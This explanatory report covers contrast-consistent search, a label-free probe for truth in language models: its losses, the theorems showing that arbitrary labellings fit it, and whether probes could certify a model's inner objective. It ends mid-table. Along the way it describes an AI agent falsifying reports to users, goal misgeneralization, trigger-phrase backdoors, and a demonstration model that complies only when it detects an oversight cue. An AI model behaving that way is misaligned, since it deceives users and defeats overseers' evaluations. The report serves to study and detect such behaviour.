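# Consistency-based probes without labels, their degenerate solutions, and the certification of inner objectives

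## Probes, labels and inner objectives

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers study these numbers because a model's outputs alone may not reveal what it has learned. One of their most common tools is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true or whether an agent is misleading its user.

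Probes ordinarily learn from examples labelled with the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the best-known method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It looks for a direction inside a language model along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values. Label-free methods are attractive when people cannot supply the answers. For example, AI safety researchers have long worried that a trained model might pursue an objective other than the one its developers trained it on, but nobody has a collection of models labelled with their true objectives.

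### Activations and probes

An activation h(x) is the vector of numbers a network computes at a given layer for an input x. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a single entry of this vector, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions in the whole space instead. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept can correspond to a direction φ. The projection φ·h(x) then measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding φ to the activation pushes the model's behaviour towards it. In its strong form, the hypothesis covers every concept, so that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions. Barez and colleagues find better support for the weak form, in which only some concepts correspond to directions. A network may also store more features than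 its activations have dimensions. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and a projection onto one also partly measures others.

Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). For a yes/no property the probe computes

p(h) = σ(w·h + b),

where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. To train it, a researcher collects n activations h₁, …, hₙ, attaches a label yᵢ of 1 or 0 to each, and adjusts w and b to minimise

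L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log p(hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(hᵢ)) ].

The network stays frozen. All the training signal in this loss comes from the labels yᵢ, which the probe is trained to match. A method is label-free if it fits w and b without being given the correct answer for any training example, so it needs another source of training signal.

Accuracy, the share of held-out examples the probe gets right, is the simplest score. It depends on a threshold, usually 0.5, and it overstates how good a probe is when one class is rare. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both problems. It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking.

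A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positives when the false-alarm rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) put AI agents through simulated everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and had a language-model judge compare each agent's report to its user with the record of what the agent had done. They then trained a logistic-regression probe to detect falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the record contradicts. On 332 real runs, 37 of them positive, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the positive runs. At 1%, it caught 18.9% (7 of 37). The false-alarm rate counts turns, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one alarm is presumably higher than 1% or 2%. The activations came from a separate open-weight model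 that reread the transcripts, not from the agent that wrote the report, so whatever the probe detects is recoverable from the text of the run.

A good score on held-out data shows that a property is decodable, meaning that the activations contain enough information to recover it. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses the information, since a network can retain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A flexible probe may also succeed by fitting noise. The usual check is a control task, which involves retraining the probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones.

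### Base, inner and behavioural objectives

Training is a search in which the learning algorithm tries settings of a network's parameters and keeps those that do well by some criterion. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this criterion the base objective. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the base objective is generally the expected total reward.

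Training may sometimes find a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. If a trained model is an optimizer, the criterion it uses to choose is its inner objective, which they call a mesa-objective. This is whatever criterion training found that gave good results on the training data, not one that a programmer wrote down. Many models have no inner objective. Training optimizes an image classifier for low error, but the classifier generally doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for anything.

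A system's behavioural objective is what it appears to optimise, judging by its behaviour. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective if trivial ones count, such as behaving exactly as a bottle cap behaves. Whether a model has an inner objective, by contrast, is a fact about its internal structure.

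Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with a maze. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. An agent that reaches a door in training therefore meets both the intended objective and a rival one, "reach something red".

| What the agent reaches | In the training mazes? | "Reach a door" | "Reach something red" |
|---|---|---|---|
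| A red door | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Something neither red nor a door | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| A blue door | No | 1 | 0 |
| A red object that is not a door | No | 0 | 1 |

In the training mazes, every route earns the same reward whether the objective is to reach doors or to reach red objects, so the learning algorithm would make the same updates to the network whichever objective the programmers had written down. What the agent ends up pursuing then depends on what is easier for the network to learn, and on luck. Recording the agent's behaviour in those mazes would not show which objective it had learned, because both fit the recording perfectly. A tester could separate them with blue doors, or with red objects that are not doors, but only after thinking to vary colour.

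Experiments have since produced the same pattern. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned a platform game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent could run past it to the end, as if it had learned "move right". They also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the maze in a simpler form and trained over 1,000 agents in it. In one batch of 100 that differed only in their random seed, most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, while several had no preference. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. The agents receive an image as three separate grids of red, green and blue values, and Ramanauskas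 and Şimşek concluded that each agent had come to detect its target mainly through one of these grids, rather than by colour or shape as people understand them. This explanation fits the data only moderately well (one preference explains 56% of the variance in the other), but it suggests that anyone who tests for an objective by listing candidates may leave out the right one.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured choices, so their results concern behavioural objectives. Evidence of an inner objective requires looking at the mechanism. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They found that the network stores its planned moves in 59 identifiable channels. Erasing the stored contents of these channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other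 37 channels. The network also has something like a set of internal values for its plans, which differ from the training reward. The reward deducts 0.1 for each step, but the internal values do not depend on path length, and the network favours short routes only because they link up sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agents with inner objectives exist, but they regard it as unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

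### Why the labels are missing

One difficulty with labels for truth is that people may not know the answer. Burns and colleagues point to models whose raters cannot evaluate the text they read. Rewarding text that looks right may then teach a model to write convincing falsehoods. Another difficulty is that a model's belief can differ from the fact. A model that repeats a popular misconception may represent it as true, or it may represent the correct answer and imitate its training text anyway, and we cannot tell which from a label that records the fact.

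Belief is hard to label even in simple cases. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Google's Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, another company's model. Someone assembling a dataset of lies would probably include Gemini's claim "I am Qwen." But it was very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim, while in other scenarios a simple instruction to stop roleplaying almost always restored its usual identity. They interpret this as evidence that the Qwen prompt changed what the model believed, in which case the claim was honest.

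Burns and colleagues fitted the CCS probe without labels, but they needed labels to tell a good probe from a bad one. Averaged over five models and ten datasets with known answers, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, against 83.7% for logistic regression trained on the labels, which they treat as a ceiling.

That check is also missing for inner objectives. The Sokoban network comes closest to a naturally trained model with a known objective. It is a small network built for one game, and even after inspecting every channel by hand, researchers could only partially describe its objective. Nothing comparable is available for a large language model.

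The red doors example suggests that behaviour may not supply reliable labels, and *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the problem more generally. If a model can respond to signals that accompany evaluation, a finite set of behavioural tests cannot, in general, distinguish an aligned model from one that is aligned only when those signals are present. The paper's demonstration model complies when it sees an explicit oversight cue and stops complying when the cue is gone.

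Another way to get ground-truth labels is to train a model to have a known hidden objective. Smith and colleagues think this is promising but doubt that it makes the labels reliable. A model trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger phrase may have learned something like a conditioned reflex, in which case it would be wrong to label the model as pursuing a hidden goal.

### Directions, detectors and certificates

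Suppose a researcher probes the maze agent and finds a direction along which activations are high whenever a door is in view. Concluding from this that the agent wants doors would conflate three different claims.

One claim is that a direction exists. The probe's score supports this, but it is a weak claim, because the agent has to see doors to reach them whichever objective it has. Every training door is also red, so a probe fitted in the training mazes cannot distinguish a door direction from a red direction. Finding one direction also doesn't rule out others. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes that separated deceptive from honest arguments with over 90% accuracy at best. They then repeatedly projected out the direction they had just found and looked for another, counting between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on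 the model.

A stronger claim is that a detector, meaning a procedure that outputs a verdict about a model's internal property, reads the objective from that direction. For this to be true, the direction must carry what the agent uses to choose among plans, not just something it perceives. Interventions are the natural test, and probes can do badly on them. In the Sokoban network, edits guided by earlier probes for the agent's movement produced the intended action 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for edits to the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues had identified by inspection. The probes had put weight on channels that were only correlated with the plan. Passing such a test would not by itself show that the direction carries the objective, because it could instead carry a plan that the objective selected and that drives behaviour.

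Whether the detector deserves trust on a particular model depends on how often it errs and whether error rates from other models carry over. They may not, since a new random seed was enough to change an agent's preference in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze. Barez and colleagues accept probes for triage and for generating hypotheses, but they list evaluating alignment or safety from probing results as an inappropriate use.

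A certificate is meant to support that last kind of trust. The closest existing use of the word is in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), where Leike and colleagues hoped for "safety certificates" that would give a third party grounds to trust a system. These could be a score on a secret test suite, evidence from interpretability or a machine-checkable proof. Other papers use a mathematical standard. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes formal proofs that a system meets a safety specification relative to a model of the world. In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026), a certificate is an inequality that, if it holds, settles whether a particular feature has a close enough match. Proofs of this kind cover only what someone has formally specified. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) states that a cryptographic certificate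 establishes the encoded condition but leaves open whether that condition captures safety. For inner objectives, it is unclear how to encode the condition in the first place.

None of these uses quite fits, and there seems to be no established notion of a certificate for a model's objective. This report therefore uses a new working definition, under which a certificate is a detector's verdict about a model's inner objective, together with evidence that such verdicts are reliable for that model. The evidence need not be a proof. For the maze agent, "it pursues doors" is a verdict. It would become a certificate if the detector had distinguished door-seekers from red-seekers among agents whose objectives were known independently of it, and there were reason to think this agent resembles them in the ways that matter to the detector.

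It is unclear whether a label-free test could ever produce a certificate in this sense. Following CCS, one might state conditions that any genuine objective must satisfy, search the activations for something that meets them, and report the result. For truth, CCS relies on the assumption that few other features in a language model would pass the same consistency test. A version for objectives would rely on a similar assumption, but people would have no answer key with which to detect its failure. It is therefore important to know how well the assumption has held for truth, where people can check it.

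## How contrast-consistent search works

Burns and colleagues built CCS on the observation that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to a clear-cut question, so the probabilities of the two should sum to one. Given a set of yes/no questions, the method produces a linear probe that can answer new ones.

### From a question to a probability

The first step is to answer every question both ways. "Are cats mammals?" becomes a contrast pair, where x⁺ is the text "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ is "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, and nobody has to know which. Other opposite answers also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review.

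The researcher then runs the model on both texts and records the activations h(x⁺) and h(x⁻), usually at the last token (a word or piece of a word). Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose for illustration that they contain three. The first depends on whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No", the second on the subject matter, and the third on whether the statement is true. For the question about cats, let

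h(x⁺) = (4, 1, 3) and h(x⁻) = (−4, 1, −1).

The two activations differ most in the first number, which is no help. A probe that read only this number would give confident probabilities that sum to one, and would answer "Yes" to every question. CCS therefore subtracts each group's mean:

h̃(xᵢ⁺) = h(xᵢ⁺) − μ⁺ and h̃(xᵢ⁻) = h(xᵢ⁻) − μ⁻.

Here μ⁺ is the average activation over all texts that end in "Yes", and μ⁻ is the average over those that end in "No". If μ⁺ = (4, 0, 1) and μ⁻ = (−4, 0, 1), the pair becomes (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, −2). The first number is now zero in both, and the two differ only in the third. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but they consider this less important.

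Next, a linear map and a sigmoid turn each activation into a probability that the statement is true:

p(x) = σ(w·h̃(x) + b).

Suppose training starts from w = (1, 1, 1) and b = 0. The sigmoid receives 3 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", so p(x⁺) = 0.953 and p(x⁻) = 0.269. These sum to 1.222, which is too much. The consistency loss penalises the excess:

L_cons = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² = (0.953 − 0.731)² = 0.049.

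A probe that always outputs 0.5 would bring this loss to zero, so Burns and colleagues add a confidence loss, which is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero:

L_conf = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}² = 0.269² = 0.072.

The full training loss is the average of both terms over all n pairs:

L_CCS = (1/n) Σ [L_cons + L_conf].

For the cat pair, the two terms add to 0.121. An optimiser can lower this loss by changing w. The weight on the second number adds the same amount to both sigmoid inputs, which pushes the sum of the probabilities away from one, so that weight should shrink. A larger weight on the third number pulls the probabilities apart. With w = (0, 0, 1.5), the inputs are 3 and −3 and the probabilities are 0.953 and 0.047. The consistency loss is then zero and the confidence loss is 0.002.

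To answer the question, CCS averages the two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes":

p̃(q) = ½ [p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))].

This gives 0.842 for the starting probe and 0.953 for the trained one. A value above 0.5 counts as "Yes". Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times from random starting weights and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels.

Their confidence loss is slightly asymmetric. It is zero if a probe assigns both statements probability 0, and one if it assigns both probability 1, although the two mistakes are equally bad. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) corrected this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* by squaring the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Later work often uses their version.

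### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, textual entailment, story completion, reading comprehension and common sense. They used about nine prompt wordings per dataset. They sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), fitted the probe on 60% of them and tested it on the rest.

The main baseline was zero-shot prompting, which takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Models are often biased towards one answer whatever the question, so the calibrated version moves the threshold until the predictions split evenly between the two answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over datasets and prompts.

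| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of the five above | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat calibrated zero-shot by four points on average, mostly because of T5, but did worse than calibrated zero-shot on RoBERTa. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot. CCS was right just 61.7% of the time on GPT-J, the only one of the six models with the decoder-only design that most current chatbots use.

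Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS would still work when the model's own answers got worse. They started the prompt with a series of absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to imitate the nonsense in its prompt while still representing the right answers.

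The evidence for that reading is fairly weak. The prefix barely affected most of the other models, and GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy rose by three points. Burns and colleagues also found similar effects when the prefix contained correct answers, so UnifiedQA may have done worse simply because the prompt was unusual. The stable CCS result also depended on using activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. With activations from the decoder, which writes the output, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as zero-shot accuracy did.

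Another experiment gives better evidence that CCS can recover more than the model's output does. Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words. They gave it prompts with no masked words and put the candidate answer in the middle, so the output at the last token should have carried little information about the answer. On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, against 71.6% for a method that used the model's outputs. Probes fitted only on Amazon reviews also transferred to other tasks, averaging 71.8% across datasets. This was slightly higher than the average for probes fitted on each dataset separately, so CCS had probably found something more general than a quirk of one dataset.

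These results made reading a model's beliefs without labels seem feasible. If fitting a probe does not require people to know the answers, researchers could check the method on questions people can answer and then use it on questions they cannot. Burns and colleagues imagined applying CCS to an agent trained to play Diplomacy, a game that rewards lying, because the agent might represent internally that it was lying. But they did not test CCS on any model that lies. They noted that CCS needs a model that actively evaluates whether its input is true, and that it is unclear when models do this.

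Later tests on a newer model gave both higher and lower accuracies. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran CCS on Llama-2-7b with nine datasets and 30 random starts for each. Using activations at the answer token, they got 99% or 100% accuracy on simple statements about cities, translations and comparisons, and 93% on Amazon reviews, but only 59% on a test of cause and effect and 54% on one of textual entailment. On SNLI, another entailment dataset, accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points between starts, so the random starting weights could determine whether the probe worked well.

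### Which end means "true"

Flipping the sign of the trained cat probe's weights, so that w = (0, 0, −1.5), swaps the probabilities to p(x⁺) = 0.047 and p(x⁻) = 0.953. They still sum to one and are just as far from 0.5, so the loss is the same, but the probe now classifies the claim that cats are mammals as false. Flipping the sign of the weights (and of b, if it is not zero) also reverses the answer to every other question. CCS can therefore find a line along which true and false statements separate, but its loss does not determine which end of the line is "true".

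Burns and colleagues settled this by using the test labels to compute accuracy under both readings and reporting the higher one, a step that Farquhar and colleagues call truth-disambiguation. It takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it means that no probe can score below 50%. A probe that is right on a fraction a of the questions scores max(a, 1 − a), so one that is right a quarter of the time scores 75%.

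*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) reported that untrained probes with random weights averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Trained CCS probes did better, but comparing them with a coin flip instead of with untrained probes overstates how much the training helped.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues propose a way to determine, without labels, which end of the probe means "true". Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" at opposite ends. If the probe tracks truth, one statement is true and the other is false, so the conjunction "cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" must be false. The researcher gives the conjunction to the model, and the end where its activation falls is the "false" end. The disjunction, with "or" in place of "and", must be true and should fall at the other end.

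The method is logically sound, but Burns and colleagues present it only as possible in principle and did not use it in their evaluation. It requires the model to represent the truth of compound statements in the same direction as that of simple ones. Mean subtraction can also defeat it. Every conjunction built this way is false, so subtracting the conjunctions' own mean would remove the shift that is supposed to reveal the sign. Centring conjunctions and disjunctions together would avoid this, but then a probe that responded to the words "and" and "or" could give the wrong sign. Knowing the sign is also of little use if the probe tracks something other than truth.

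### Where labels still enter

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, gives an unusually explicit account of where a method of this kind depends on labels. The method is a close relative of CCS. It uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracts one activation from the other, and takes the dominant direction of these differences. Write the difference for pair i as

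dᵢ = sᵢ(hᵢᴬ − hᵢᴮ),

where sᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on which sentence is true. The dominant direction depends only on the sum Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ. Each sᵢ appears there squared, and so drops out. Someone could scramble every label and the method would still find the same line.

Vicidomini therefore calls this step, but not the whole procedure, label-free up to sign. Writing the pairs, choosing the sign and scoring the result all require knowing which sentence is true. The same distinction is useful for CCS, whose loss also contains no labels.

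Building a contrast pair by adding "Yes" and "No" to a question doesn't require knowing the answer. But in two of the ten datasets, the task is to choose a text's topic from more than two options. For these, Burns and colleagues paired the correct topic with a randomly chosen wrong one. They needed the labels to guarantee that each pair contained a right answer.

They also balanced the datasets so that each answer was correct about equally often, which mean subtraction relies on. In the example above, both groups had a mean of 1 in the third number because each contained as many true statements as false ones. Suppose instead that the correct answer to every question is "Yes", with true statements averaging 3 on this number and false ones averaging −1. Then μ⁺ = (4, 0, 3) and μ⁻ = (−4, 0, −1), and subtraction turns both versions of the cat question into (0, 1, 0), removing the difference between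 true and false. Real datasets are rarely so extreme, but questions such as "Does this email contain an attack?" would have the same answer nearly every time, and a researcher would need labels to balance them.

Some of the models Burns and colleagues used had already been trained on labelled data. UnifiedQA was trained on question answering, and their versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa were fine-tuned on entailment. The DeBERTa experiment with uninformative outputs shows that CCS can work without such fine-tuning, at least on Amazon reviews.

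Burns and colleagues mostly avoided using labels to choose layers, tokens and prompts. They used the last layer by default and chose between the encoder and decoder by taking whichever had the lower unsupervised loss. But when they tested how few pairs CCS needs, they trained on the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which they needed labels to identify.

Later users are also tempted to choose the layer and token by accuracy, because both choices can affect it substantially. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that adding "That's right!" to the end of the text could sharply reduce CCS accuracy at GPT-J's last layer, while a probe eight layers earlier lost less accuracy. Schouten and Bloem raised accuracy on SNLI from 71% to 85% by probing the full stop after the answer token instead of the answer token. A researcher who picks a layer or token for its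 accuracy has used labels, even if the probe was trained without them.

To estimate how much choosing the best layer can inflate a score, Vicidomini randomly swapped "true" and "false" within pairs and repeated the whole procedure, including the layer search. With these random labels, the best layer averaged an AUROC of 0.588 on 45 pairs of common facts, rather than the chance level of 0.5. The real labels gave 0.938, so selection explains only a small part of that result, though it could explain much more of a weak one.

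The CCS loss is a poor guide to a probe's accuracy, even though it is the obvious measure to use when there are no known answers to score the probe against. In the 2023 experiments, trained probes sometimes had a higher loss on new questions than a probe that always outputs 0.4, yet still answered most of the questions correctly.

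## Why arbitrary labellings satisfy the consistency loss

The CCS loss depends only on the two probabilities that a probe assigns to each pair, and a great many probes assign probabilities that pass its consistency test. Some ignore the text altogether, and others follow a rule unrelated to truth. Burns and colleagues assumed instead that few features other than truth would pass.

### Constant outputs

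The simplest degenerate solutions output the same probability for every text. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has zero consistency loss, which is why CCS also needs the confidence loss. The confidence loss is not enough on its own either, because a probe that always outputs 0 brings it to zero while assigning zero probability to both answers to every question.

With both terms in place, the 0.5 probe has a loss of 0.25, but another constant does better. Under the original two-term loss, a probe that always outputs k scores

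L(k) = (2k − 1)² + k² = 5k² − 4k + 1,

which is lowest at k = 0.4. The consistency term is then 0.04 and the confidence term 0.16, for a total of 0.20. Any linear probe can get this score by setting its weights to zero and b to about −0.41, so a loss above 0.20 is worse than a probe could manage without looking at the activations. The constant probe has no opinion on any question, since p̃ = ½[k + (1 − k)] = 0.5 whatever k is.

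Because the original confidence loss is asymmetric, a probe that always outputs 0.6 has a total loss of 0.40. With the symmetric version from Farquhar and colleagues, constant outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 both have a total loss of 0.20, so the constant solutions remain.

### A probe for every labelling

Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems about probes that give varied, confident and wrong answers, which are harder to spot than constant probes.

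Theorem 1 starts from any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. The rule might give the correct answer, but it might also record whether the question contains the letter "z", or the results of a series of coin flips. Now take the probe

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

For each question, this probe outputs 1 for one text and 0 for the other. The outputs sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero. The smaller output is 0, so the confidence loss is also zero. No probe can do better, since neither term can be negative. The probe's answer is

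p̃(q) = ½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q),

so it says "Yes" exactly when the rule gives 1. Every possible rule therefore has a probe with a perfect score.

A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so a real CCS probe can only approach this score. Theorem 2 covers imperfect probes. It states that for any probe p and any labelling g, there is a new probe that has the same loss as p but answers as g does. On each question where p already gives the answer in g, the new probe keeps p's two outputs. Where p gives the opposite answer, the new probe outputs 1 − p(x⁺) in place of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) in place of p(x⁻).

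To see that the loss stays the same, consider a pair with replaced outputs. Its consistency loss is now

[(1 − p(x⁺)) − p(x⁻)]² = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²,

because the replacement only changes the sign of the quantity in brackets. The symmetric confidence loss squares the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and the replacement only reorders these four numbers. The averaged prediction, however, goes from p̃ to 1 − p̃, which reverses the answer. (Strictly, this requires that p̃ is not exactly 0.5.)

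This argument would fail with the original confidence loss. If a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the replacement outputs 0.1 and 0.8, and the original loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01. The symmetric version is 0.01 for both pairs.

The sign ambiguity of CCS, which one bit of information resolves, is a special case of Theorem 2. But the theorem also lets us reverse the answers to any subset of the questions. A set of n questions has 2ⁿ labellings, so picking out the right one takes n bits, as much information as a complete set of labels.

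### An example with four questions

The table compares a probe that tracks truth with one that tracks whether the question mentions an animal. Each cell in the last two columns gives p(x⁺) and then p(x⁻).

| Question | Correct answer | Mentions an animal | Truth probe | Animal probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Is the Sun a star? | 1 | 0 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 |
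| Are spiders insects? | 0 | 1 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Is the Moon a planet? | 0 | 0 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.95 |

In every cell, the two outputs sum to 1 and the smaller is 0.05, so both probes have a loss of 0.05² = 0.0025 per pair under either version of the confidence loss. The truth probe gets all four questions right. The animal probe gets two right, and would still get two right if its answers were reversed.

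Four yes-or-no questions can be labelled in sixteen ways, and each labelling has a probe with this same loss. If we score each probe on either its answers or their opposites, whichever are more accurate, as Burns and colleagues did, two of the sixteen probes get 100%, eight get 75% and six get 50%.

### Which labellings a linear probe can express

Both theorems assume a probe can output any number for any text. A CCS probe has to compute its output from a text's activations, using the same weights for every text, and there may be no weights that produce the animal column. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. They prove that the rival probes exist as functions, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them.

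The following calculation, which is this report's own, suggests that linearity may rule out almost nothing on a typical training set. Suppose there are n contrast pairs and each activation contains d numbers. Mean subtraction makes the n "Yes" activations and the n "No" activations each sum to zero, so the 2n vectors span at most 2n − 2 dimensions. Assume that the vectors are in general position, which here means that these two sums are the only linear dependencies among them. This requires 2n − 2 ≤ d.

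Under that assumption, we can choose the values of w·h̃(xᵢ⁺) and w·h̃(xᵢ⁻) freely, as long as the "Yes" values sum to zero and the "No" values do too, and some weight vector w will produce them. Now take any labelling that gives 1 to m of the questions and 0 to the other n − m, with at least one question in each group. Set b = 0, pick a large number K, and require

w·h̃(xᵢ⁺) = K/m if question i has the label 1,

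w·h̃(xᵢ⁺) = −K/(n − m) if it has the label 0,

and w·h̃(xᵢ⁻) = −w·h̃(xᵢ⁺) in both cases.

The "Yes" values sum to K − K = 0, and so do the "No" values, so a suitable w exists. Since σ(−a) = 1 − σ(a), the two probabilities in each pair sum to one. As K grows, these probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the loss approaches zero. A linear probe can therefore fit any labelling of the training questions except the two that give every question the same label.

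Mean subtraction rules out the all-"Yes" and all-"No" labellings. To answer "Yes" to every training question, a probe would need w·[h̃(xᵢ⁺) − h̃(xᵢ⁻)] to be positive for every i, but these numbers sum to zero. In the four-question example, six dimensions would be enough to express the other fourteen of the sixteen labellings.

For most of their datasets, Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions. With one prompt wording, that makes 600 pairs, and a linear probe needs 1,198 dimensions to fit every labelling of them. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 dimensions, enough for up to 2,049 pairs. UnifiedQA's have only 1,024, enough for 513 pairs, which is a little short of 600. The original paper usually pooled about nine wordings per dataset, which gives about 5,400 pairs and would require more than 10,000 dimensions. With too few dimensions, a linear probe can't fit every labelling, though it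 may still fit many.

General position is also a strong assumption in practice. Two texts that differ by one word have similar activations, and separating them according to an arbitrary labelling may take very large weights. Training that stops after a fixed number of steps, or that penalises large weights, may never reach weights of that size. The calculation therefore does not predict that CCS will return a random labelling, but it does mean that a low loss on a few hundred training pairs is very weak evidence that a probe has found truth, or anything else.

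### What new questions can rule out

Scoring the probe on pairs it was not trained on gives much better evidence against random labellings. If a probe has fitted a list of coin flips, the list contains no information about a new question, so there is no reason for the probe's outputs on the new pair to be consistent. If those outputs were close to 0 or 1 and independent of each other, they would agree half the time. Each agreement gives a symmetric loss of 1, so the average loss would be about 0.5, much worse than the 0.20 of a constant probe.

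Probes do seem to overfit somewhat in this way. Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reported that trained CCS probes often accepted or rejected both members of a new pair. Removing the small penalty on large weights made the loss on new pairs much worse. But Roger's probes still answered most new questions correctly, and those of Burns and colleagues transferred to other tasks. Probes that had only memorised random labels could not do this, so CCS evidently finds something real in the activations, at least on these datasets.

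Features other than truth can also carry over to new questions. For example, whether a question mentions an animal is as well defined for new questions as for old ones. If the model represents this in a form that a probe can use, a probe that tracks it will have a low loss on new pairs too. Testing on new pairs can therefore rule out labellings that correspond to nothing in the model, but it can't identify which of several real features a probe has found.

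The number of real competitors could be very large. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes features that determine the activations linearly from features that a linear probe can recover, and finds that a layer can hold exponentially many of either kind. This result is about how many features activations could store, not how many a given model contains. But it means we cannot assume there are few competitors just because the activations have a few thousand dimensions.

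### The exclusive-or objection

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of both texts in each pair, and some CCS probes learned to tell the two words apart. A good objection is that a probe that detected "Shed" would output 1 for both texts in a "Shed" pair and 0 for both texts in a "Banana" pair. Its consistency loss would be 1 on every pair, the worst possible, so CCS should avoid it. The same objection applies to the animal feature, since "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" both mention an animal.

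Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, describes raising doubts of this kind about the experiment and then testing the reply. The reply is that CCS does not need a probe that detects the word. It needs the probe in Theorem 1, whose output depends on both the word and the answer:

| Text ends with | Probe that detects "Shed" | Probe in Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|
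| "positive. Shed" | 1 | 1 |
| "negative. Shed" | 1 | 0 |
| "positive. Banana" | 0 | 0 |
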